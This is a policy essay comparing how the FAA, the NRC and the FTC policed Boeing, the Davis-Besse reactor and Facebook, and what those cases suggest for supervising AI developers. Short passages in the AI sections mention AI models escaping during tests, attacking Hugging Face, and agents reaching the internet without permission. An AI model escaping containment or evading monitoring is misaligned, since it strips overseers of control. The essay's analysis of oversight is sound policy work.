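In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directly addressed several of the failures. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must examine the assumptions behind a new safety-critical feature before delegating work on that feature. The FAA approves the representatives a manufacturer picks, and they have the right to speak directly to FAA engineers. The law also forbids managers to interfere with them.

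These changes are sensible, and the disclosure rule in particular would have made the simulator result much harder to hide. The ban on interference has worked less well. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, a small fraction of the list price of one 737 MAX, for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that after a representative found that a 737 MAX did not comply, a Boeing employee pressed the representative to sign it off so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

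Before the crashes, the FAA had been moving away from punishment. In 2015 it adopted a policy of handling more violations through counseling and training. Enforcement actions by its aircraft certification office fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019, and the Government Accountability Office found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the new approach worked. Ayres and Braithwaite would also start with persuasion, but only because a company knows that the regulator will escalate to harsher measures if persuasion fails.

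### The production cap

After the door panel blew off, the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 of its 737 MAX jets a month until the company could show that its factory was under control. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, call the cap unprecedented.

A cap has some advantages over a fine. It keeps costing the company money until the problem is solved, so the company gains by solving it quickly. Suppose Boeing wants to build nine more aircraft a month than the cap allows and would earn $10 million on each. The cap then costs it $90 million a month, so within three months it has cost more than the 2021 criminal penalty. The regulator can impose a cap by withholding permission, without proving in court how much the company gained from a violation. A cap is also easier to impose than a grounding, because airlines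 can keep flying their aircraft and passengers don't lose their flights.

The real cost to Boeing is harder to work out. The company has a long list of orders, so it can sell later many of the aircraft it cannot build now. For much of 2024 it was building fewer than the 38 a month that the cap allowed, partly because of a strike and partly because it had slowed the line to fix its own problems. The cap cost Boeing nothing during those months, though it still removed the temptation to speed up too soon.

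In an audit soon after the accident, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks on its production of the MAX. Boeing and the FAA later agreed on six measures of whether the factory was ready to build planes faster, including the skill of its workers, shortages of parts and the hours spent redoing faulty work. By July 2025 Boeing's chief executive described most of the six as stable but said rework still needed to improve. The FAA sent inspectors to review the production lines. It raised the limit to 42 planes a month that October and to 47 in May 2026.

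This is reasonable evidence that the factory improved, but much of it comes from Boeing, and the FAA based its approval partly on Boeing's figures. The cap also coincided with a criminal investigation, a new chief executive and angry airlines, any of which could have led to the same improvements.

The FAA has kept some control as production rises. In September 2026, Boeing was taking longer than planned to stabilize 737 MAX production at 47 a month because it could not make wings fast enough, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reports that the company is aiming for 52 a month in 2027. Boeing has built a new production line to reach that rate, but Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) report in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that it must complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft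 from that line.

Certification has become slower too. The FAA approved the largest version, the 737 MAX 10, only in October 2026. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) reports that the approval followed extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. Boeing (2026) says the new version has an improved system for measuring the angle whose false readings triggered MCAS. Congress had made that improvement a condition of exempting the aircraft from a newer standard for cockpit alerts.

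### Is aviation a success of regulation?

Defenders of the FAA can point to one of the best safety records of any industry. In 2018 the agency calculated that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, over roughly 90 million flights. The FAA delegated work to manufacturers throughout that time, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

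Regulation deserves part of the credit. After an airliner flew into a Virginia mountain in 1974, the FAA required airlines to install equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Independent investigators examine each serious accident and publish their findings, and pilots can report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment. But engines also became more reliable, simulators improved training, and airlines know that crashes can put passengers off. Nobody can say with much confidence how much of the 95% each cause accounts for.

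The record is also weaker evidence for the FAA's certification process than it appears. The American figures exclude both MAX crashes because they happened to foreign airlines, even though the FAA had certified the design. Most of the aircraft that US airlines flew safely in those years were designs the FAA had approved before it let manufacturers choose their own representatives. A decline in the quality of certification can take years to cause accidents. The House committee thinks the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

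### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI developers know far more about their products than any official does, as Boeing does about its aircraft. A government with too few experts will be tempted to let the companies check themselves, as California largely does. Boeing's representatives legally acted for the government, which gave them more formal independence than an AI company's safety staff have, but they still kept their worries inside the company. A duty to disclose dangerous test results, even when no rule required the test, seems at least as useful for AI models as for aircraft.

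The FAA's stronger powers are harder to copy for AI. Aviation has detailed, agreed tests for whether an aircraft is safe enough to carry passengers, and engineers can say in advance what counts as a failure. AI has no comparable tests, so a regulator licensing a model would often have to rely on judgment. The developer would also usually know more about the model than the regulator did. Both problems would make the regulator easier to pressure and harder for outsiders to check.

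An aircraft is also easier to stop than an AI model. A grounding order keeps an airliner on the ground, and every airline knows which of its aircraft the order covers. In most places, AI developers have no license that a regulator could revoke, and a regulator cannot recall model weights that a company has published or a thief has copied. Aircraft do most of their harm in service, after certification, but the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, so a license required only from the point of sale would have come too late.

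A production cap might translate better to AI, because the most capable models need large amounts of computing power. A regulator could refuse to let a developer train a larger model, or run more copies of an existing one, until it had fixed a known weakness in its safeguards. The regulator would need the legal authority to do so and a way to measure whether the weakness was gone, whereas the FAA already had inspectors who knew what a properly bolted door panel looks like.

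## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and the Davis-Besse reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and can order a plant to shut down. It supervises plants more closely than regulators supervised Boeing, whose own employees did most of the checking. Yet in March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the reactor's lid. The corrosion had gone on for at least four years while NRC inspectors worked at the site.

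### How resident inspection works

A resident inspector is a regulator's employee who works permanently at the site they inspect. The US government first tried this at nuclear plants in 1974, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists. By 1981, two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, every operating site had resident inspectors.

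Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC has about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed the faults it recorded. Plant employees can bring safety concerns to them. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit. Until recently, routine inspections by both groups took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical site.

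Federal rules, reproduced by FindLaw, entitle inspectors to "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees. The company must give them an office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant employees and limits how long they can stay at one plant, to keep them from getting too friendly with the people they watch.

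Industry fees covered about $546 million of the NRC's $626 million budget in fiscal year 2004, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation of the Davis-Besse case by Congress's auditors. The agency then had about 2,900 employees. The fees give plant operators a reason to lobby for fewer inspections, but a plant manager can't fire an inspector or hold back a promotion, whereas Boeing could do both to its authorized representatives.

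Since 2000 the NRC has graded what its inspectors find as green, white, yellow or red, with red the most serious. Every plant gets the same baseline inspections, and plants with poor results get extra ones. This resembles Harrington's scheme, in which a regulator focuses on firms with bad records. The weakness is that a plant with an undeserved good rating gets less of the scrutiny that might correct the rating.

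The NRC can also fine an operator, or change, suspend or revoke its license. By 2004 it had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after control room staff at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania fell asleep on duty. The maximum fine in 2004 was $120,000 per violation per day. When Davis-Besse shut for 42 days of routine refueling in 2000, its owner spent $23 million on replacement electricity, or about $550,000 a day, more than four times that maximum.

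### What the inspectors saw

The water that cools a reactor like Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks and stays liquid, the acid can quickly corrode carbon steel. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes passed through a steel lid six inches thick. Some of the tubes cracked, and water leaked onto the lid.

The NRC had several signs of trouble in the years before anybody found the hole:

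- In 1998 the plant's unexplained water loss rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. The owner, FirstEnergy, repaired a faulty valve the next year, but the loss stayed at two to four times its old level.
- Workers had to clean boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The coolers had seldom needed cleaning before.
- Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times. They also contained particles of rust.
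- During the refueling in 2000, a FirstEnergy official said, he showed one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-colored acid on the reactor lid.

The inspector told GAO that he did not remember the photographs but would not have thought them significant. He assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy recorded that it had cleaned the lid, but it had left some of the acid in place because the restart schedule did not allow enough time. The company had also begun treating the repeated cleaning of the coolers as routine maintenance, which made an abnormal event look normal.

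Each sign had an innocent explanation, and the water loss was below the NRC's limit of 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak that caused the hole was 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. An inspector who checked only whether the plant met the limit would not have found the leak.

A specialist might have recognized the pattern, but the information didn't reach one. The resident inspectors told their regional office about conditions at the plant, but officials there did not consider the signs important enough to pass on. The regional inspector who oversaw the refueling in 2000 did not know about the NRC's own notices on boric acid. The regional office was busy with plants that had worse records, and for long periods it had no senior engineer responsible for Davis-Besse. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout.

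The NRC had known for more than a decade that tubes were cracking but thought the cracking too slow to be urgent. France and Japan took it more seriously. France required a thorough inspection of the tubes each time a reactor shut down to refuel, and Japan replaced the most vulnerable lids before it had found any cracks. Britain's expert AI testers lack the legal access that the inspectors at Davis-Besse had, but those inspectors did not know what rust in an air filter could mean.

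### The shutdown order that the NRC never issued

In the spring of 2001, a plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the tubes in its reactor lid. Such cracks are especially dangerous because a tube can snap off and let cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why waiting was safe. An inspection required shutting the reactor down, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut down to refuel anyway.

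NRC staff had good reason to suspect that Davis-Besse had cracked tubes and leaks. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had them, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In September the staff concluded that the plant would meet only one of five safety principles if it ran past December without an inspection. They drafted a shutdown order, which went to the commissioners for information on 21 November. Eight days later, the official in charge of reactor regulation decided that the plant could run until 16 February if FirstEnergy took extra precautions.

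The license prohibited any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the lid. According to GAO, the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground, but nobody could get that proof without shutting the plant down. The staff based the draft order on a potential hazard instead. The NRC's risk estimate understated the danger but still exceeded the level the agency generally accepts.

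The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, investigated the decision and found that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The Inspector General also concluded that the NRC seemed to have adopted an unreasonable informal standard of acting only on absolute proof of a safety problem. One of the agency's official goals at the time was to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry.

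The commissioners rejected most of this. Their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the expert staff had all agreed that running the reactor until February posed no significant safety concern. The NRC's request had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the hole, so Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by what workers found later.

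That is a fair defense of the staff's technical prediction but a weaker one of how they made the decision, because the NRC took a year to explain its reasons in writing. Meserve conceded that it should have done so sooner, and GAO could not tell from the records whether the decision had been reasonable. Inspection is also more valuable than this defense implies, partly because inspectors sometimes find a problem that nobody predicted.

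The hole reached a stainless steel liner about three-sixteenths of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the liner had burst, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor, and a failure of the backup systems could then have let the fuel melt. The advocacy group Public Citizen notes that the NRC later found serious defects in the plant's emergency cooling.

In 2004 the NRC estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months after the February shutdown. If it had lasted only two months, FirstEnergy's original plan to run until 31 March would have left a margin of about two weeks. The NRC's compromise therefore did some good, though the December deadline would have been safer.

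### What FirstEnergy paid

The NRC would not let Davis-Besse restart until it was satisfied with the repairs and the management. FirstEnergy installed a new lid, replaced the plant's managers and agreed to have outsiders assess its safety culture every year for five years. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost about $640 million, more than half of it for replacement electricity.

The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about 19 times as much as its two financial penalties combined. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, then the largest in its history. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case, and it admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the reactor. Juries later convicted two former employees of concealing information. The NRC's control over restarting the reactor was a far heavier sanction than any fine, as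 was the case with the grounding of the 737 MAX.

But the costs came too late to make FirstEnergy careful. For more than a decade, mainly to save money, it had put off a modification that would have let workers inspect and clean the whole lid. Its managers probably didn't imagine a two-year closure, just as Boeing's chief project engineer didn't know how dangerous MCAS was.

### Whether the will was missing

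The NRC's decision in November 2001 can be explained fairly well by a lack of will to use the people and powers it had. Officials suspected a violation and had a draft order ready, but they accepted a later date that suited the owner. A lack of will doesn't explain the resident inspectors' failure in 2000. They did not recognize the signs, so they would have let the reactor restart even if they had been braver.

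FirstEnergy's deception also makes the NRC look less timid, because in the fall of 2001 headquarters was relying on the company's false information about the condition of the lid. But the photographs from 2000 were at the plant, where the NRC's resident inspectors could have asked for them. Nobody connected the argument at headquarters with what the inspectors could see.

Regulators are understandably reluctant to order a shutdown. An official who closes a safe plant causes a large, visible loss, and the owner will complain. One who lets a risky plant run will usually face no consequences, because serious accidents are rare. Clear rules can help by deciding in advance who bears the burden of proof. In doubtful cases, a reactor keeps running unless the owner must prove that it is safe. GAO recommended specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, but the NRC disagreed, saying it already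 had enough guidance.

### The case that the system works

No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, and the plants have become more reliable. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the NRC's senior staff, reports that the number of events each year that could have led toward a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. Emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as common as in the early 2000s. Findings worse than green also fell sharply, partly because the NRC changed how it grades security problems.

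Besides the inspectors, King credits better maintenance and new equipment that made the plants less dangerous. The industry also has its own inspectors. Months after the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that run nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate it. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of people whose opinion matters. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

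This peer pressure works partly because an accident at one plant could hurt every nuclear company. It could turn the public against all of them, and if the damages exceeded the operator's own insurance, federal law would make every reactor owner contribute. Each company therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others behave. AI developers also share a reputation to some extent, but they have no comparable insurance pool, and a careful developer might gain customers from a rival's accident.

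INPO did not catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse either. Its reviewers work in an industry where the government can close a plant that ignores them, so its record is weak evidence of how well peer review would work alone. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, a vote by one of the NRC's five commissioners, calls INPO's work a complement to independent inspection, not a replacement.

### Fewer inspections since 2025

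The improved safety record has become an argument for inspecting less. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and a May 2025 executive order by President Trump directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. In February 2026 the staff proposed cutting routine inspections at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. The commissioners approved most of the plan the next month.

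The plan keeps two resident inspectors at each plant. Its cuts fall more heavily on visiting specialists, and resident inspectors will take over some of the specialists' work. This seems a mistake given Davis-Besse, where the resident inspectors lacked specialist knowledge more than time at the plant. The plan also reduces the hours inspectors spend reviewing boric acid corrosion.

The commissioners cut one of the most technical inspections further than the staff had proposed. The staff wanted to replace a program that averaged 280 hours a year with a 175-hour engineering inspection every year. The commissioners decided to hold that inspection every three years instead, according to *Staff Requirements*, the record of their decision (Herrera, 2026). That averages about 58 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the old level.

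A less visible change, which may matter more, is that inspectors will generally include a problem in their public reports only if it has actually affected safety equipment or the plant's operation. A problem that might cause trouble later will usually count as minor. The company must still fix it, but outsiders will find it harder to notice a pattern. The NRC asked itself the same kind of questions about Davis-Besse, where a rule introduced in 2000 kept minor problems out of inspection reports and the reports stopped mentioning the leaks. Region III, the NRC office that oversees Davis-Besse, formally declined to support the new screening rule.

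Supporters of the cuts reasonably argue that a regulator should not spend the same effort on safer plants. Weaver, in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, adds that the NRC can restore the inspections if safety declines significantly. But Crowell points out that inspection hours rose to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012, so some of the improvement happened under heavier inspection than the NRC had before the cuts. Corrosion can also take years to show up in accident figures, and experienced inspectors may have left by then. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, warns that the changes rely more on companies to find and correct their own faults.

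Other changes point the same way:

- The NRC will stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028. The companies will run these security drills while the NRC watches, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).
- A white finding no longer counts toward closer oversight if the company identified the problem itself, under a decision that Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, records. This rewards honesty, but it also weakens the response to a plant with repeated problems.
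- Inspectors can stay at one plant for ten years instead of seven. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, gives the reason as continued difficulty in filling the posts. Experience at a plant is useful, but three more years also give an inspector more time to grow close to its staff.

The NRC has also become less independent of the White House. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules for White House review. The May 2025 order told the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*), and in June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. In November 2026 the NRC also limited the work of its independent committee of reactor experts to new designs and the most important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed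 Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

Herrera's memorandum refers to the agency's resources moving "from oversight to licensing". Crowell recalls that investigators of Three Mile Island blamed the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and neglecting those already running.

### What an inspector would need to see at an AI company

California's AB 1 would place evaluators inside AI companies, and the nuclear rule of access equal to an employee's is a good starting point. A desk at headquarters would be of little use, because most of what matters at an AI company happens on computers elsewhere. An inspector would need accounts on the company's internal systems and permission to talk to staff without a manager present. Four kinds of activity matter most:

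- **Training runs.** The inspector should know when a large run starts, how much computing power it uses and what the model can do at each stage. Otherwise the office may first hear of a dangerous ability when the company is ready to sell the model.
- **Internal use.** The inspector needs to see which systems an unreleased model can reach, what it is allowed to do without approval, and whether anybody reads the alerts from the monitoring software.
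- **Test results.** Summaries are not enough, since Boeing's alarming simulator result stayed in internal documents. The inspector needs the original results and logs, including those from failed tests and abandoned models.
- **Security.** This covers who can copy the model weights, who has tried to, and whether the barriers around a test environment actually hold. An inspector could ask for a demonstration instead of accepting a diagram.

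Small repeated failures, like the losses of control alleged in California's complaint against OpenAI, deserve particular attention. Engineers could come to treat each escape as a routine nuisance to clean up, as workers at Davis-Besse did with the clogged air coolers. An on-site inspector could notice this long before an incident was serious enough to report under SB 53.

The inspector would also need colleagues who compare companies. In 2001, the strongest reason to suspect a problem at Davis-Besse was that other plants had found cracks, and a weakness in one developer's test environment may likewise exist at its rivals. Placing two inspectors at each of ten developers would take only 20 people, but they would need specialists to call when they saw something they did not understand. Those specialists are harder to find in AI than in nuclear engineering, and the companies can pay them more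 than a regulator can.

An AI regulator could also avoid some of the argument over proof by agreeing in advance on a few conditions for stopping. For example, a developer might have to pause a test if an agent reached the open internet without permission, and could resume only after showing how it had closed the gap. An inspector could check that condition without proving that the next escape would cause a disaster.

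## Facebook, the Federal Trade Commission and the five-billion-dollar fine

Boeing and FirstEnergy lost far more money while their aircraft and reactor stood idle than they paid in fines. Facebook, now called Meta, never had to stop any of its operations. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that pursues companies for deceiving consumers. This was the most any company had ever paid for violating people's privacy, but two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too weak.

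### The 2012 order and the outside assessor

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users about privacy. Facebook had told them, for example, that outside apps could see only the information they needed to work, when the apps could see nearly everything. The company settled under a consent order that became final in 2012. The order banned it from misleading people about privacy and required it to run a program for managing privacy risks.

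Facebook initially paid no fine, because the FTC usually can't seek one for a first deception, only for breaking an order. A company under an order is therefore much like a firm on Harrington's bad list, whose next violation costs more. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, puts the maximum fine at $42,530 per violation.

The order also required an outside firm to assess the privacy program every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was safe. By then Facebook had known for more than a year that the developer of a personality quiz had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

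About 270,000 people had used the quiz app, but Facebook also let it collect information about their friends. The app obtained data from about 87 million profiles, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026), and Cambridge Analytica used the data to target political advertisements in the 2016 election. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after journalists exposed the scheme.

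The FTC's staff found other violations. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would stop letting apps collect data about users' friends, but it let some favored developers continue until 2018. Internal documents that Chopra describes show that Facebook let apps keep collecting excessive data if they spent enough on its advertising, and cut off those that spent less.

The FTC had the right to demand documents from Facebook throughout these years, and an assessor, PwC, was reporting on the company. The FTC still learned about Cambridge Analytica from the news. One problem was that PwC worked for the company it assessed, much as Boeing's authorized representatives did. PwC also relied heavily on what Facebook's managers told it about their own controls.

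### What Facebook agreed to in 2019

The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit, according to *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019), in which the three commissioners who approved the deal defended it. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing.

The company also accepted a stricter order:

- A board committee of independent directors oversees privacy. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controlled nearly 60% of the votes, but removing a committee member for doing the job in good faith takes two-thirds.
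- Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, and every year that the whole company does. He could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification.
- The outside assessor must rely mainly on its own fact-gathering and testing, and the FTC can dismiss it.
- Facebook must tell the FTC within 30 days when it discovers that an incident has compromised the data of 500 or more users.

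The last of these duties applies even if no one is injured. In that respect, Facebook has to report more about leaked profiles than SB 53 requires an AI developer to report about escaped agents.

### Whether the FTC could have got more

Simons and colleagues compared the settlement with what the FTC would probably have won in court. The largest civil penalty a court had awarded the FTC in a contested consumer protection case was $168 million, against the satellite television company Dish Network for its telemarketing. The theoretical maximum in that case was more than $727 billion. They also doubted that a judge would have reorganized Facebook's board, since nobody claimed its structure was illegal. In their view, it was up to Congress to decide how much data a company may collect.

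Chopra objected that the majority had not cited an estimate of what Facebook gained from its violations. In 2012, the FTC obtained $22.5 million from Google for breaking an FTC order, more than five times the agency's estimate of Google's gains. Chopra thought a proper analysis would put Facebook's gains well above $5 billion. He also complained that the new order let Facebook decide how much data to take, provided it wrote down its reasons. He compared this to asking carmakers to document the pros and cons of installing seatbelts instead of requiring them to do so.

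The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, wrote in a letter quoted in NewsBusters' *FTC Commissioner Wants to Take Zuckerberg to Court* (2019) that she was skeptical the terms would have "a meaningful disciplining effect". She wanted to sue both the company and Zuckerberg.

The majority was probably right that a judge would have awarded less. That makes $5 billion a good result for the FTC's lawyers, but whether Facebook profited from breaking the order depends on how much it gained, and the majority gave no figure for that. If the company had expected only an even chance of getting caught, the penalty would have had to be twice the gain to cancel the expected profit.

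In the settlement, the FTC gave up all claims that Facebook had broken the 2012 order before June 2019, including claims about violations the agency had not discovered. Simons and colleagues described such releases as ordinary bargaining chips, but this one seems hard to defend. It gave a company that had hidden a violation the same protection as one that had confessed everything, which removed a reason for companies to come forward.

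### How investors reacted

Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked, as MIT Technology Review noted. This is weaker evidence that the fine was trivial than critics often suggest, because investors had already allowed for most of it. Facebook had told them that April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. The rise suggests that the settlement was no worse than they had feared. They may also have been relieved that the FTC had left the advertising business alone, which would support the dissenters.

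### The 2023 allegations

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking its promises again. It alleged that the company had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on a messaging app for children, and had kept sharing data with some apps after saying it would cut them off. The FTC also said the new outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. Some of the alleged conduct predated the $5 billion settlement, so the allegations are only partial evidence that the fine failed to deter Meta. The assessor's findings suggest that the stricter assessment rules did some good, since the previous assessor, PwC, had reported no such problems.

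In 2019 the FTC majority said that another violation could justify a penalty above $5 billion. In 2023 the agency instead proposed to tighten the order. The changes would have barred Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps.

Meta went to court to stop the FTC from changing the order on its own. They were still arguing in late 2026, when a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that his court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The FTC majority had defended the settlement partly as a way to avoid years of litigation, but enforcing it led to years of litigation anyway.

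### When a fine works as a price

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay to do something the law permits, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something it forbids. A fine is legally a sanction, but a company can treat it as a price if the amount is predictable and affordable and paying it settles the matter.

Treating a fine as a business expense can be acceptable when the fine equals the harm. A factory that pays the full cost of its smoke will pollute only when its goods are worth more than the damage. This approach fails for the worst AI accidents, which could do more harm than any developer could pay for.

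A small fine can even make behavior worse, as the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They ran an experiment with ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. For four weeks the researchers only counted the late parents. Six centers then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for each child whose parent came more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was about 1,400 shekels. The other four changed nothing.

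Late pickups at the centers with the fine rose over the next few weeks to about twice their earlier level. There was no such increase at the other centers. After twelve weeks the six centers dropped the fine, and parents kept coming late about as often as when they had to pay.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Before the fine, parents did not know how the center would react if they were often late, and the fine showed them that the worst outcome was a small charge. The fine may also have led parents to see the teacher's time as a service they could buy rather than a kindness they shouldn't abuse. Dropping the fine did not bring back the uncertainty or the guilt.

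The experiment involved a few hundred families and a tiny fine, and a much larger fine would presumably have worked. Corporations also don't feel guilt, as parents do when they keep a teacher waiting. But the people who work for them have consciences, and safety at an AI company depends partly on engineers who object to a shortcut because it is wrong. Once the law caps the fine for that shortcut at $1 million, a manager can reply that the company has budgeted for it. The danger is greatest when the fine is small and replaces a norm that was preventing most of the misconduct.

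### New Mexico's $25 billion judgment

New Mexico sued Meta over its privacy promises and Cambridge Analytica's use of the data, and won a much larger sum than the FTC had. In September 2026 a jury found 43,899,720 violations of the state's consumer protection law, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the total came to $219 billion before the judge reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta is appealing.

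New Mexico had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the sum affected its stock price. Meta's lawyers wanted no more than $3.4 billion. After the judge announced the $25 billion award, Meta's shares were trading 2% higher, according to MPR News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). On a market value of $1.8 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $36 billion, which is more than the penalty.

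The state's own test, which the award failed within hours, is a poor one, because a penalty that investors expect can deter a company without moving its shares on the day a judge announces it. Investors may have feared the full $40 billion or expected Meta to win on appeal, and the company was due to report its quarterly earnings that afternoon.

The delay is a better reason to doubt that the award will deter anyone. The judge ruled ten years after the election in which Cambridge Analytica used the data. If a company values money a year from now at 10% less than money today, a $25 billion penalty in ten years costs it less than $9 billion when it decides how to act. Interest of 15% a year now discourages Meta from dragging out the appeal, but doesn't make up for the decade before the judgment.

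### The maximum penalties for AI developers

Meta also trains frontier AI models, so the table uses its revenue to compare the penalties in AI laws and bills, including a 2026 Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner. Meta's revenue was more than $200 billion in 2025, according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026). The table uses $200 billion and, for SB 1047, assumes a model trained with $1 billion of computing power.

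| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Amount for Meta | Share of yearly revenue | Time Meta takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.0005% | Under 3 minutes |
| Schatz–Warner bill (proposed) | $250,000 per violation per day | About $91 million for one violation over a year | 0.05% | 4 hours |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $100 million, then $300 million | 0.05%, then 0.15% | 4 hours, then 13 hours |
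| EU AI Act (in force) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $6 billion | 3% | 11 days |

Only the European penalty is large enough to matter much to a company of Meta's size. But for a developer with $1 billion in revenue, a year-long violation under the Schatz–Warner bill could cost 9% of revenue, three times the European maximum. A fixed amount is hardest on the companies with the least money, while a percentage rises with revenue. SB 1047's penalty would have grown with the cost of training but not with sales, so it would have shrunk if computing power became cheaper.

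The number of violations can matter more than the cap on each one. New Mexico's limit of $5,000 per violation is far lower than SB 53's $1 million, yet it produced a theoretical maximum penalty larger than Meta's yearly revenue. If a developer published a false statement about its safeguards, a court applying SB 53 would have to decide whether that was one violation or many. A legislature that wants a predictable deterrent should specify how to count violations.

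The theoretical maximum is also a poor guide to what a company will pay. The judge in New Mexico awarded about 11% of the maximum, and Dish Network paid far less than 1%. European officials may likewise settle for much less than 3%. Comparing fines to revenue can also be misleading, because a developer that spends more than it earns might struggle to pay a fine that Meta would barely notice. None of these figures reflects how likely a regulator is to discover the violation, and in Facebook's case discovery depended on journalists.

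### Making executives personally liable

Shareholders bear a company's fine, though they usually had no part in the decision that led to it. Chopra argued that the FTC should charge executives who take part in a violation or negligently ignore one. Officers of a company under an FTC order must take all reasonable steps to comply with it, and the agency had won penalties from individual officers whom the original order didn't name. It had also charged the heads of several small companies in privacy cases. The Facebook settlement instead released the company's officers and directors from liability, though the majority cited no deposition of Zuckerberg.

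Simons and colleagues answered that Zuckerberg's certifications would hold him accountable, and that this did more good than "venting frustration with individuals". Prosecutors tend to charge people close to the paperwork, such as a technical pilot at Boeing and two employees at Davis-Besse. A certification has the clear advantage of making a false statement easier to trace to the chief executive who signed it.

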